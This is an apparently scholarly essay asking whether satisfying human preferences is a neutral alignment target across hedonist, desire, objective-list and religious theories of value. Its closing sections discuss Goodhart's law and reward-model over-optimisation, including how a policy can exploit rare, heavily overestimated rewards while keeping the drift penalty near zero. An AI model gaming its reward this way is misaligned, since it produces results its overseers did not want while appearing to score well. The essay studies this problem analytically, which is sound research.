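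The result is ordinal utility, in which the numbers record only the order of someone's preferences. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent this as well as 100, 50 and 1. A reward model keeps slightly more information, because the gaps between its scores matter too. Harsanyi says economists liked the change because it freed them from an outdated psychology in which people do everything for pleasure, and because it let them work from choices, which anyone can observe, rather than happiness, which only introspection reveals.

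An economist can use preferences to predict bread sales without taking a side on what makes a life go well. But when she recommends a policy, she also has to assume that people ought to get what they prefer. Economists often appeal to consumer sovereignty, the principle that consumers' own choices should determine what an economy produces, whatever an official thinks would be good for them. This is a moral or political principle, and being able to predict bread sales without a theory of value does not support it.

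Harsanyi argued for a principle of this kind in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977). He calls it preference autonomy, and it holds that when we ask what is good or bad for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". Part of his case sounds like an appeal to neutrality. He sees no reason for a moral theory to assume in advance that people always seek pleasure, since someone who gives a friend a present mainly wants to please the friend, not himself. He is also unpersuaded by the philosopher G. E. Moore's view that what counts is mental states of intrinsic worth, such as those involved in friendship or the appreciation of art. People plainly want other things too, and Harsanyi does not see how anyone could prove that they shouldn't.

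But preference autonomy is a rival to hedonism and to Moore's view, so it is not neutral between them. It implies that being well off consists in satisfying one's suitably corrected preferences. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* distinguishes theories on which preference satisfaction constitutes welfare from approaches on which it is only evidence of welfare. Harsanyi holds a theory of the first kind. The chair's argument requires only the weaker claim that everyone has some reason to pursue preference satisfaction, whether or not they think it good in itself.

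The claim that we should respect people's preferences is easily confused with the claim that satisfying those preferences is what makes their lives go better. Hard cases show which claim a person is making. Harsanyi repeats the story that Freud refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he would rather think in torment than be unable to think clearly. For Harsanyi, a patient's own considered judgment settles what his true interests are. He applies the same rule to a drug addict who carefully weighs the facts and decides to keep the habit. A hedonist can agree that we should respect Freud's decision and still think it made his last weeks worse for him. Anyone who insists that it cannot have been worse for Freud, because he preferred it, has left common ground and is defending desire satisfactionism.

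Harsanyi, too, restricts which preferences count. He includes only informed ones and excludes those that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argues that morality rests on goodwill towards others, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help him hurt another. Most people would presumably agree with the exclusion, but it comes from a moral theory, not from the preferences themselves.

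De Vita, in *Individual preferences and social justice*, finds it disturbing that preference autonomy remains immensely influential in welfare economics. *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* makes the hedonist objection that Harsanyi's reasons for moving from actual to informed preferences, followed to their conclusion, lead to happiness instead. Many people care about others' welfare for its own sake, so a theory that counts preferences counts some welfare several times. If a boy's mother and grandmother both want him to be happy, his happiness counts three times, while an orphan's counts once.

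Governments often compare policies by cost-benefit analysis, which measures welfare by how far people satisfy their preferences, and measures preferences by how much people would pay. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (2009), Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson point out that people's preferences are not always self-interested, and that false beliefs can lead even selfish people to prefer what is worse for them. They conclude that welfare is not simply preference satisfaction, but that preferences can still be evidence of welfare.

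In *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, Hersch quotes Hausman's claim that preference satisfaction can be evidence of wellbeing "regardless of what theory of welfare one accepts", which is very nearly premise 2. Hersch sets out three conditions under which the claim holds: the person must have true beliefs about her options, be a competent judge of what is good for her, and aim at her own wellbeing when she chooses.

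Any of these conditions can fail. Somebody who does not know that her drink contains arsenic may choose to drink it. Another person might drink it knowingly, because only her death would convince the authorities that the same poison is in the water supply of millions. Her choice is informed and admirable, but it is not evidence that the drink is good for her. The novelist's wish to send his letter tonight fails the first condition, since he does not know about the flaw in his chapter. Hausman (2012) argues in *Why Satisfy Preferences?* that there is little reason to satisfy preferences when the conditions fail. So the evidential view supports satisfying preferences with exceptions, which somebody has to recognise.

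Checking whether a person judges well what is good for her seems to require some idea of what is good for her. Hausman answers that platitudes are enough. Nearly everyone agrees, without needing a philosophical theory, that enjoyment makes a life better and illness makes it worse. Hersch takes this to mean that policymakers can use platitudes to find the kinds of situation in which people choose well, and then trust people's choices in similar situations where no platitude applies.

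Hersch objects that platitudes give us just as much reason to trust other measures, such as surveys of life satisfaction or figures for life expectancy and literacy. When these measures conflict with people's choices about which policy is best, the evidential account gives no reason to side with the choices. This is a serious problem for the step from premise 4 to the conclusion. If the hedonist accepts preferences only as evidence of pleasure, she could presumably accept a wellbeing survey too, and might well like it better.

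The chair's best answer is that preferences are more practical for training an assistant. Developers can use a comparison of two replies directly to teach it whether to begin with the praise or the flaw, whereas a literacy rate is no help with that choice and a yearly survey helps only very indirectly. Preferences therefore have an advantage as training data that they may not have as a measure of national welfare, but this is not yet a reason to make them the target.

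### When a developer does not know which theory is right

Even a developer who faces no disagreement from others might be unsure which theory of value is correct. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, and one common proposal is to weight each theory by how likely one thinks it is.

Suppose the developer gives desire satisfactionism a 40% chance of being right, and hedonism and an objective list theory 30% each. She then scores some possible targets out of 100 according to each theory. The numbers are invented.

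| Target | Desire satisfactionism (40%) | Hedonism (30%) | Objective list (30%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfy preferences | 100 | 70 | 60 | 79 |
| Maximise pleasure | 60 | 100 | 40 | 66 |
| Promote the goods on the list | 50 | 50 | 100 | 65 |

Preferences are clearly the developer's best choice of target, even though she thinks desire satisfactionism is probably false. They are the best target according to one theory and tolerable according to the other two, so she does not have to rely entirely on one theory.

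The result depends heavily on the 70 and the 60, which are guesses about how well preferences track pleasure and the goods on the list. If those scores fall to 30 and 20, the average for preferences drops to 55 and preferences come last. The result also depends on which targets she compares. A fourth target might satisfy preferences except where doing so would deprive someone of a great deal of pleasure or knowledge. If it scored 90, 85 and 80, it would average 85.5, more than preferences alone. Moral uncertainty is a reason to hedge, but satisfying preferences alone is not obviously the best way to do so.

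The scores also have to share a scale. Perhaps the objective list theorist thinks far more is at stake than the others do, so each of her points should count three times. The averages for the original three targets then become 115, 90 and 125, and promoting the list wins. Philosophers have no agreed way to make such comparisons. Some theories do not fit the table at all. For example, a duty never to lie is hard to express as a score out of 100.

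Russell's machines are uncertain only about what people prefer. Their first principle settles that they should pursue those preferences. If everyone told such a machine that hedonism was true, it would treat this as more evidence about what people prefer, whereas a machine that was uncertain about value itself would have to consider whether they were right. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) lists moral uncertainty among the new challenges that come with aligning AI to a society's values, and warns that emphasizing the aggregation of preferences may miss important parts of the question.

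### How much alignment research relies on preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the preference-based approach dominant in alignment. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how dominant it is in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They started from four heavily cited papers, including the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences and the InstructGPT paper. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, ranked these by citations, and discarded papers that mention value alignment only in passing, which left 94. Two team members read each paper and answered a list of questions about how it treats values.

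They found that 82% of the papers use preferences as a stand-in for values, while 9% base values on principles. About 87% use utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly, and 90% treat values as measurable. Yet 79% neither define nor describe what they mean by values, and 91% do not identify a specific group of people whose values the system should follow.

The sample probably exaggerates how much the field relies on preferences. All four starting papers are about learning from human comparisons, so the papers that cite them are likely to use comparisons too. Someone who started from work on machine ethics or formal verification would presumably find fewer papers that use them. The sample also ends in 2024. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that it is small and do not claim that it is complete.

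Their readings are also less certain than the percentages suggest. They report average agreement between annotators of around 85%, but the fifteen agreement figures in their table average only about 70%. The annotators agreed 85.5% of the time on whether a paper treats values as preferences or principles, and 84.2% on utility maximisation, so the main findings are fairly solid. But they agreed only 54% of the time on whether a paper assumes one basic value or several, so that result is too uncertain to rely on.

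Researchers can use preferences without believing that they are neutral, and most of these papers seem to offer no argument either way. A few make arguments close to the chair's. Smart and colleagues quote a 2018 paper on reward modelling in which Leike and colleagues claim that their approach is "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", provided that developers can supply enough feedback. They also quote Burns and colleagues, who assumed in 2023 that developers need not solve the hard philosophical questions about human values before aligning a superhuman research model well enough to avoid catastrophe. The second claim is more modest because most theories of value agree that catastrophes are bad, so it could be true even if preferences favour one theory over the others.

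The first claim is premise 3 with a condition added, and the condition may not be enough. Li (2026) argues in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that developers should not rely on preferences without discussing what they are supposed to represent. In her hospital example, nurses may learn to focus on holistic care and speaking up for patients, while doctors may learn to focus on accurate diagnosis and treatment. A developer who pools their rankings of an AI system's replies could lose this difference entirely. Collecting more rankings would make the average more precise but would not recover the difference.

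## The objection that preferences derive from value

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Critics of preferentism similarly ask whether something is good because people prefer it, or whether people prefer it because it seems good to them. In the second case, the preference derives from their belief that the thing is valuable for reasons other than being preferred, and they could be wrong about those reasons.

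The novelist prefers to send his letter tonight. If a friend asked him why, he would probably say that the chapter is finished, or that an agent he admires is taking new writers this week, and not that he prefers it. If the chapter is not really finished, his reason disappears, and it is hard to see why anyone should still care about the preference.

### What each theory puts first

The committee's chair gives the first answer to Socrates' question. Fehige and Wessels (1998) express a similar belief in *Preferences*, that morality is in essence all about welfare and welfare is all about preferences. They admit that some people now think this view is unsound and old-fashioned.

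Hedonists hold that value lies in pleasure, so they correct preferences by how things turn out to feel. Someone who orders the lamb because she expects to enjoy it is making a prediction that may be wrong. Even hedonists who define pleasure by what people like or want count only preferences about experiences. The moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon treats their view as a rival to desire theories in *The Status of Well-Being* (1996), because it implies that satisfying a desire for anything other than an experience does not benefit a person.

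An objective list theorist treats the goods on her list as prior to preferences. Scanlon describes a man who is happy only because he does not know that his seemingly devoted friends are skilful deceivers. The man would choose to go on seeing them. Scanlon thinks this life is worse for him than an equally happy life among real friends. A list theorist would correct the man's preference by pointing out that he is not getting friendship.

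Kantians are harder to place. Many of them think that a person's rational choice gives value to the ends she sets herself, which sounds like the chair's answer. But she has this authority because she can choose for reasons, and her preferences cannot make it permissible to deceive anyone. A Kantian would appeal to the moral law to correct the novelist's wish to invent a prize, but would be slow to overrule him for his own good.

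Religious believers disagree about Socrates' original question. Some hold that an act is right because God commands it, and others that God commands it because it is right. Neither group thinks that human preferences make an act right, so both correct preferences by something else, such as scripture or conscience. Religious ethics can also concern happiness as well as duty. *God, the Good, and Utilitarianism*, a volume in which the utilitarian Peter Singer debates Christian ethicists, notes that Christians agreed for centuries with Aristotle that ethics is about happiness. A believer who holds this view could see preferences as attempts to find happiness, some of them badly misdirected.

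### The argument step by step

The objection needs several premises, which are not equally secure:

A. When someone prefers a thing, her reason is usually some feature of the thing, not the fact that she prefers it.

B. That feature, not the preference, is what makes the thing good.

C. When the feature is missing, the preference gives nobody a reason to satisfy it.

D. Rival theories disagree about which features make things good, so they find preferences mistaken in different cases.

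E. So supporters of those theories can share preferences as a target only on conditions that differ from theory to theory.

Scanlon accepts a strong version of the claim that preferences derive from value. He thinks a desire hardly ever gives someone a reason to act, because people look to whatever makes the object of the desire desirable. The obvious exceptions are matters of taste. Someone who prefers to end a letter with "Kind regards" rather than "Best wishes" may have no further reason for the choice. A defender of the objection can answer that the letter writer likes the sound of the phrase and that this pleasure is the reason, but liking the sound of a phrase is very close to preferring it. These exceptions matter for AI because developers use preference methods largely for tone and style, where the objection is weakest.

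Even if people would want what is good for them once they fully appreciated it, it does not follow that wanting it makes it good. Scanlon supposes that if he fully appreciated how speaking French well would change his life, he would strongly want to master it. He would then probably have a reason to learn French, and learning it would probably be good for him. But the desire seems to contribute nothing to either, since the French novels and conversations were there to enjoy before he had it.

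A desire satisfactionist can reply that people seldom think about their own desires when they decide what to do, just as they seldom think about their eyes when they admire a view. Their desires may still matter. Suppose two sisters know exactly what French novels are like, but only one cares for them. Reading Flaubert will probably do more for her than for her sister, even though the novels are the same. An objective list theorist can answer, for example, that the other sister would miss the enjoyment, or that her talents lie elsewhere. But the desire satisfactionist can explain the difference too, so establishing B takes more than a report of what people think about when they choose.

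A separate difficulty for desire theories is that people can want almost anything. Scanlon's examples include wanting a distant star to have a certain chemical composition and wanting blue to have been Napoleon's favourite colour. It would be odd if these facts made the person's life better. Full information might remove such whims, but other desires survive it. Scanlon may admire a woman he has no connection with and want her to succeed in her struggles, all the more as he learns her story, but her success does not seem to improve his own life. Some defenders of the theory therefore count only what a person desires for her own sake.

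A person who knowingly drinks arsenic to expose a poisoned water supply poses a similar problem for hedonists and list theorists who treat preferences as evidence of wellbeing. In Scanlon's terms, what she chooses may be worthy of choice without being good for her. Her preference derives from several values, and a theory of wellbeing covers only some of them.

### A man who turns on radios

The best test of C is a preference with no reason behind it. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being in a strange state that disposed him to turn on any radio he saw that was off. He did not want to hear music, news or anything else. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, add that a man in this state does not act by reflex. He will go into a room because he believes there are radios inside, but not if he believes they will explode. But he feels no attraction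 to turning them on. Quinn thought the state might help to explain the man's behaviour, but that "it does not make the act sensible".

Quinn gave no argument for this verdict, so Smithies and Weiss supply one. They argue that a person has a reason to do something only if it would be rational for her to believe, on reflection, that she has one. If the man reflected, he would notice that he does not enjoy turning on radios, that it helps nobody, and that his habit of doing it does not count in its favour. He therefore could not reasonably conclude that he had a reason to do it.

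The chair defined preferring a reply as being disposed to choose it. Suppose a member of the writers' association always picks the longer of two replies, although she does not enjoy it more or learn more from it, and could not say why she picks it. A reward model would learn this disposition along with her others, and the assistant would start writing longer replies. This would satisfy her preferences as the chair defines them, but it is hard to think of anyone who would be better off, which makes the case awkward for the chair.

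Desire satisfactionism can survive the radio man case, though, by using Heathwood's reply to Parfit's drug example, that a desire counts only if its object attracts the person. Smithies and Weiss similarly argue that the radio man has no desire to turn on radios, and that feelings of attraction and aversion do give people reasons. So the case counts only against treating every disposition to choose as a preference that matters. Smithies and Weiss also restrict their argument to what is rational for the man given what he knows, setting aside what would be advisable given all the facts. Someone who cares about the novelist's good will care about both.

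### A man who counts blades of grass

Unlike the radio man, Rawls's counter of grass enjoys what he does. Critics often use the example against desire theories, but Rawls drew the opposite conclusion. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) defines a person's good by the plan of life he would choose with full awareness of the relevant facts and after careful thought about the consequences. The man could evidently do other things, since he supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee. Rawls says that we would first look for another explanation, such as that he acquired an aversion to people early in life and might be counting to avoid them. But if he enjoys only counting, and there is no feasible way to change this, Rawls concludes that counting is good for him.

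Rawls's conclusion depends heavily on the last condition. If the man has no better option, an objective list theorist can agree that counting is best for him and still think it a poor life. She and the chair would then give an assistant the same instructions, which would include finding him a map of the local lawns if he asked for one.

They would disagree if a year of therapy could give the man a taste for friendship. The list theorist would have a reason to recommend the therapy even if the man did not want it and would be no happier afterwards. The hedonist would recommend it only if it brought him more pleasure. The chair would need to know whether the man, fully informed, would choose to become someone with different desires. The case shows that the order of explanation between value and preference has practical consequences once somebody can change what a person prefers, though it does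 not establish which theory is right.

The grass-counting example does not distinguish the chair's view from the hedonist's, because the man gets both what he wants and a great deal of pleasure. It would distinguish them only if he wanted to count grass without enjoying it, which would make him rather like the radio man.

### A man who would rather build a monument than eat

Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, asks how to compare what different people stand to gain or lose. He calls a standard subjective if it relies only on the preferences of the people affected, and objective otherwise. He gives the example of a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. By a subjective standard, the man's claim on strangers for help with the monument should be at least as strong as his claim for help with food. Scanlon thinks it is weaker, even if both kinds of help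 would require the same sacrifice from the strangers. Scanlon allows that the man may have some claim to help with a project that matters so much to him, in a passage that Bruenig (2013) reproduces in *TM Scanlon is wrong about in-kind benefits and you might be too*.

This case concerns what others owe the man, not what makes his life go well. A desire satisfactionist could think that the monument would do him more good than food, but that strangers should still offer him food first. Scanlon supports this distinction in his later work *The Status of Well-Being*, where he argues that the measures of wellbeing people use in moral argument depend partly on ideas about what we owe one another, so they need not match how someone judges his own life. The case is a good reason not to hand out help in proportion to how strongly people want it, but it does not show that preferences derive from value.

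Scanlon's objective standard is not neutral either. The man presumably thinks he owes his god the monument, so anyone who ranks food above worship is rejecting his view. The believer on the committee might well side with the man. Scanlon concedes that the reasons for using objective standards seem inconclusive and may be circular.

Bruenig objects to using the argument to oppose cash benefits. He thinks a cash transfer is income the recipient is owed, like a wage, so other people have no special right to rank the things the recipient might spend it on. For an assistant, the parallel question is who pays for it. A member who has bought an hour of its time could say she is not asking anyone for aid. If the association pays out of a fund too small to help everyone, Scanlon's ranking of needs becomes much more relevant.

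### How people build preferences out of reasons

The ambiguity that Russell noticed in the word "values" also makes it unclear what preferences are supposed to derive from. A contributor to Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, found that AI researchers who spoke of the user's values typically meant preferences. The contributor wanted to distinguish these from objective values, which would hold regardless of what anyone preferred.

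Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons. A preference is a thin concept, because it conveys only that one option ranks above another. Many of the reasons behind it involve thick evaluative concepts, which both describe and evaluate. Calling a letter honest, for example, describes how it relates to the facts and also commends it. Applying such a concept can take several steps. To judge whether advice is helpful, a person has to work out what the recipient is trying to do and then whether the advice would get him closer to it.

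Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a three-stage model of human decisions, "evaluate, commensurate, then decide". A person first judges the options separately under each concept that matters to her. She then weighs these judgments against one another, as far as she can, to get a ranking that suits the context. Finally, she acts on the ranking.

Suppose two members of the association, Ann and Ben, read three replies to the novelist and score each out of ten for usefulness and for kindness. They agree on the scores, but Ann thinks usefulness matters twice as much as kindness, while Ben weights them equally.

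| Reply | Usefulness | Kindness | Ann's total | Ben's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise first | 3 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| Flaw first | 8 | 4 | 20 | 12 |
| Every fault, line by line | 10 | 1 | 21 | 11 |

If a developer shows Ann and Ben only the first two replies, both choose the one that begins with the flaw, so their records are identical. But Ann would like the line-by-line criticism even better, and Ben would not. The developer could predict this difference from their reasons but would have to guess from the shared ranking alone.

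Some people may be unable to weigh the concepts against each other. Philosophers call values incommensurable when they have no common measure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may neither prefer one option nor find them equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite experiments in which people had incomplete preferences of this kind.

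A reward model that gives each reply a single score cannot represent this. Suppose a third member, Carol, finds the kind reply and the useful reply impossible to compare, but the form makes her choose one. If she picks at random, her choices look like a tie, and the model gives the two replies equal scores. Someone then corrects a small error in the kind reply. Carol thinks the corrected version is better than the original, but she is still torn between it and the useful reply. The model cannot represent both judgments, because any reply that scores higher than the original kind reply must also score higher than the useful reply. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest keeping several numbers for each option, or a range, so that a system can distinguish a hard choice from a tie.

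All this is good evidence that preferences are psychologically derivative. But the model describes how people form preferences from what they value, and people can value the wrong things. A gang member, for example, may apply the thick concepts of loyalty and disrespect with great skill. The chair can therefore accept the whole account and still insist that nothing is good for a person except what that person wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also count some desires as reasons, such as an intrinsic desire to avoid pain, along with acts of will, such as settling on a career. So on their view, not every preference begins with a judgment that something is valuable.

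### Values that preferences may miss

In *Aligning AI with Human Values*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2025) argues that preferences matter for alignment only when they respond to human values. She imagines a narcissist, Adam, who always puts himself first. Adam might remain a narcissist even if somebody corrected his logic and his factual errors and gave him a vivid imagination. His preferences would reflect human values only if he could recognise and respond to those values, and the values would then be what made his preferences matter.

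The example of Adam is a more serious problem for using preferences to decide what an assistant should do than for using them to measure wellbeing. It shows that informed preferences can be morally bad, which Harsanyi had already conceded when he excluded malicious ones. It does not show that satisfying Adam's preferences is bad for Adam. A desire satisfactionist could agree that an assistant should not help him exploit people and still measure his wellbeing by how far he gets what he wants.

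Chang gives people's choices a larger role when the choice is hard. She wants AI systems to bring in a human at these points, because people's responses to hard choices reflect how human values develop. Suppose neither writing nor law is the better career for the novelist. If he commits himself to writing, he may have a reason to finish the book that he lacked before. In such cases the chair's answer to Socrates seems at least partly right, since the choice helps to settle what is worth doing and does not simply reflect it.

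Iason Gabriel's version of the objection depends on the difference between facts and values. What people choose is a fact about them, and they could be mistaken, so an AI system cannot become ethical just by learning from their choices. Somebody still has to decide which people to learn from, and whether to exclude those who are plainly unethical. The objection applies equally to a system that learns from wellbeing surveys or sacred texts, so it does not count against preferences in particular. But a developer who aims to satisfy preferences has still made a moral judgment and cannot claim merely to have followed the data.

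### Whether evolution spoils preferences as evidence

Anyone who treats preferences as a guide to value also needs a reason to trust them. Evolutionary debunking arguments, which Dale and Saad (2024) apply to AI in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, are meant to undermine that trust. The first premise is that natural selection has significantly shaped people's values. The second is that selection does not track moral truth, since there is no evident reason why knowing what is really good would have helped people's ancestors reproduce. The conclusion is that people's values are unjustified.

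Dale and Saad explain the reasoning with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have grounds for holding it.

Some of these arguments target particular values. Philosophers have tried to debunk egoistic values, belief in retribution and the habit of favouring one's own species. Others target all of morality. If one of these global arguments succeeded, we would have no grounds for thinking that a system that satisfied everyone's preferences was doing any good. Dale and Saad do not claim that the arguments succeed, and describe their standing as extremely controversial. They point out that even an unsound argument can affect alignment, because it may still change how confident a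 developer should be in a moral view.

The chair can reply directly that if things are good for people because people prefer them, then there is no independent truth that their preferences could fail to match. Dale and Saad discuss a similar argument by the philosopher Sharon Street, who concludes that moral facts depend on people's attitudes. They compare this with etiquette. Showing that people might have evolved different manners would not debunk the rules of etiquette, because the rules would then have been different too.

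The hedonist and the list theorist cannot give this reply, and the argument also threatens their theories. If evolution gave the novelist an excessive taste for praise, it may also have given the list theorist her conviction that achievement matters. Instructing a machine to follow the true moral theory, whatever that is, does not avoid the problem because, as Dale and Saad point out, choosing that instruction is itself a moral judgment, and the global argument applies to it too.

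Narrower debunking arguments may divide the committee more. A hedonist could discount the desire for status because natural selection made people want status far more than they enjoy it. A list theorist could discount the pleasure of flattery because it makes people worse judges of their own work. Each would then distrust preferences that the other still considered good evidence, which supports D.

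### Whether people can share a derivative target

The chair can grant that preferences derive from value and reply that people with different theories of value often want the same derivative things. Hardly anyone thinks that money is good in itself, yet a hedonist may want it for holidays, a list theorist for lessons and a believer for her church. Rawls counts income and wealth among the primary goods, which it is rational to want whatever else one wants, because people generally need them to carry out any plan of life. A treasurer could therefore get the members more money without asking about their theories of value.

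This reply is right that a target need not be good in itself for everyone to accept it. But money serves different ends because its owner can decide how to spend it. A satisfied preference cannot be exchanged for something else in this way. Once the assistant has sent the novelist's letter, the list theorist cannot exchange his satisfaction for a better chapter.

The chair could say that the assistant itself resembles money, because each member can direct it towards whatever she thinks worthwhile. The hedonist will ask it to plan pleasant evenings, and the list theorist will ask it to teach her Greek. As users, both have good reason to like this arrangement. But each theory is about what is good for everyone, not only for those who hold it. When the committee chooses a target for three hundred members, the list theorist also has to consider those who will never ask to learn anything.

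The table below lists four things that a member might want. For each one, it shows whether each person on the committee would still be content, based on her own theory, for the assistant to follow that preference.

| What the member wants | Chair | Hedonist | Objective list theorist | Believer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant to write his novel, which he enjoys and openly admits | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
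| To spend ten miserable years on a difficult masterpiece | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| To invent a prize that nobody will check | Yes | Probably | Probably | No |
| Sales figures every ten minutes, which neither please nor interest him | Only if this is a real desire | No | No | Yes |

Most requests are not like these, and the committee would agree about most of them. Suppose the hedonist, the list theorist and the believer each object to five requests in every hundred, and never to the same ones. Each is then content with preferences as the target for 95% of requests, which is probably better than they would manage with "maximise pleasure". But all three are content with only 85% of requests. In the other 15%, the assistant goes against one theory if it follows the member's preference and against the other two if it refuses.

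Supporters of the rival theories could try to agree on "satisfy preferences, with exceptions", but each would list different exceptions. Choosing one list means taking a side, at least where the lists differ. So the money reply shows that supporters of each theory can accept the target on their own conditions. This falls short of justificatory neutrality unless each theory also gives its supporters a reason to keep to the target when they dislike the result.

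In Rawls's model of an overlapping consensus, people do have such reasons. A citizen whose faith teaches toleration supports her neighbour's freedom of worship even when she thinks he worships badly, because toleration means accepting worship she disagrees with. The believer on the committee might accept the members' preferences for a similar reason, at least where nobody lies. The hedonist's acceptance is usually more fragile, because choices matter to her only as a guide to pleasure.

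The hedonist could still tell the assistant to follow members' choices as a general rule, even when it predicts that they will regret them, because an assistant that overrules people will often be wrong, and people hate being overruled. Such a rule would bring her much closer to accepting the target without conditions. But she would adopt it partly because the assistant is a worse judge of what will please the members than they are. As its judgment improves, she has less reason to make it defer to them.

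## Why agreement on the evidence may not survive optimisation

Suppose the writers' association judges its courses by how many members sign up for another term. This is good evidence of which courses are useful as long as the teachers are not trying to increase sign-ups. Then the treasurer starts paying teachers by the number of students who return, and one teacher starts telling all her students that they are one term away from a breakthrough. More of them return, but they write no better. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

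The hedonist and the list theorist treat preferences as evidence of what they value, much as the association first treated enrolment. Like the teacher after the pay rise, an AI system that maximises preference satisfaction gains from anything that makes people choose an option, whether or not either theorist values it.

### Ordinary options and engineered ones

Suppose the association's assistant also plans members' evenings. The table gives invented scores for seven evenings the novelist might spend: how strongly he is disposed to choose each one, how much pleasure it would give him, and how much of the goods on the list theorist's list it would give him.

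| Evening | Strength of choice | Pleasure | Goods on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting old receipts | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A dull film | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| A walk by the river | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Dinner with an old friend | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| A workshop with writers he admires | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Engineered: a feed he cannot put down | 90 | 15 | 5 |
| Engineered: a simulated literary triumph that he takes for real | 35 | 95 | 0 |

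The three columns agree on all ten pairs of the first five evenings. While these are the only options, the assistant picks the workshop whichever column it maximises. Once the engineered evenings are available, an assistant that maximises choice picks the feed, one that maximises pleasure picks the simulation, and one that maximises the goods on the list still picks the workshop.

No number of comparisons between walks, dinners and other ordinary evenings would determine which evening is best. Two rankings that agree on every pair in a set must have the same favourite within that set, but a new option can go anywhere in either ranking without changing the old comparisons. The developer could ask people to compare the feed with the workshop, but their choices would only fill in the first column, and the committee would still disagree about which column matters.

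A weak optimiser that picks from a short list of familiar evenings may never encounter this problem. A strong one picks the highest-scoring evening out of millions, and that evening may be unusual partly because people choose it for reasons unconnected with its value.

### How selection magnifies errors

A simple statistical model makes this worry more precise. Suppose that an option's measured preference score equals its value plus an error, and that value and error are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. An option that scores 4 above average then has an expected value only 2 above average. The score alone doesn't show how much of the excess comes from value and how much from error, and since both vary equally, the best estimate is that half comes from each.

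In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the general formula. If the average error is zero, the expected value above average is

score above average × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the error's standard deviation is twice that of the value, the fraction is 1/5, and the option that scores 4 is worth only 0.8. The hedonist and the list theorist would put different things into the error. For her, it includes everything other than pleasure that makes people choose an option, while the list theorist would count some of those things as value.

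With errors of this kind, optimisation raises value by less than it raises the score, but it does no harm. If value and error have equal spreads, pushing the score from 4 to 8 raises the expected value from 2 to 4, so everyone still gains from harder optimisation.

Errors with heavier tails, meaning that extreme errors are more common, can change this. Suppose value and error both have a standard deviation of 1, except that for one option in a hundred the error has a standard deviation of 10. An option that scores 4 now has an expected value of about 1.9, almost the same as before. If the optimiser raises the score to 6, the expected value drops to about 0.3, and at 8 it is less than 0.1, because a score that high nearly always comes from one of the rare large errors.

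Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider a system that accepts only options whose scores pass a threshold. They prove that if the errors in the scores are independent of value and have sufficiently heavy tails, heavier than those of value, the expected value of the accepted options falls back towards the average for all options as the threshold rises indefinitely. If the errors are independent but have light enough tails, the expected value instead rises without limit, provided that value has no upper bound.

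The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model does not prevent errors in the reward from producing a huge average reward. A policy can behave like the starting model almost all the time and very occasionally produce a reply whose reward is enormously overestimated, which keeps the penalty close to zero.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens and 16,000 replies from a language model, then searched for strings with unusually high rewards. The results were mostly consistent with light tails, which is reassuring about those two models. But they doubt that errors are independent of value in practice. The test also concerned errors in predicting preferences, so it did not measure how often people strongly want what they would not enjoy. A hedonist would count the desire for Parfit's addictive drug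 as a very large error of this second kind.

### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's experience machine extends the simulated triumph to a whole life. The hedonist has to recommend it unless she can explain why the pleasure wouldn't last. The list theorist thinks a person inside it has no friends and achieves nothing, however it feels to him. The believer might add that the person has abandoned his duties to God and everyone else.

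The chair's verdict depends on what the novelist wants. If he wants real people to read his book, the machine frustrates that desire while making him believe it is satisfied. If he only wants to feel like a successful author, the machine gives him what he wants. But the chair proposes to target whatever members are disposed to choose, and the novelist's choice may depend on how the assistant describes the machine.

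Films, games and kind words also provide some pleasure without the real thing. The committee agrees that an evening at the cinema is fine, since the novelist would choose it, enjoy it and might learn something. This agreement is of very little help in deciding about the machine, because the hedonist thinks he would lose a lifetime of bliss by refusing it, while the list theorist thinks he would lose nearly everything worth having by accepting it. Letting him spend half his life inside would be a poor compromise on either view.

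A defender of preferences can point out that many people would refuse the machine, so a system that followed their choices would not put them in it. This is an advantage over "maximise pleasure" if the list theorist is right but a disadvantage if the hedonist is right, so it doesn't make the target neutral. Following people's choices also doesn't protect them from the feed, which they do choose, or from a system that can change their minds about the machine.

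### Experiments on reward models

Researchers have measured over-optimisation in reward models. Their experiments concern the gap between a reward model and the preferences it is meant to predict, so they do not directly test whether preferences differ from value.

Human labels are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It compared pairs of replies, and they used these comparisons to train proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised replies against a proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and checked the results with the gold model. Best-of-n generates n replies to a prompt and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

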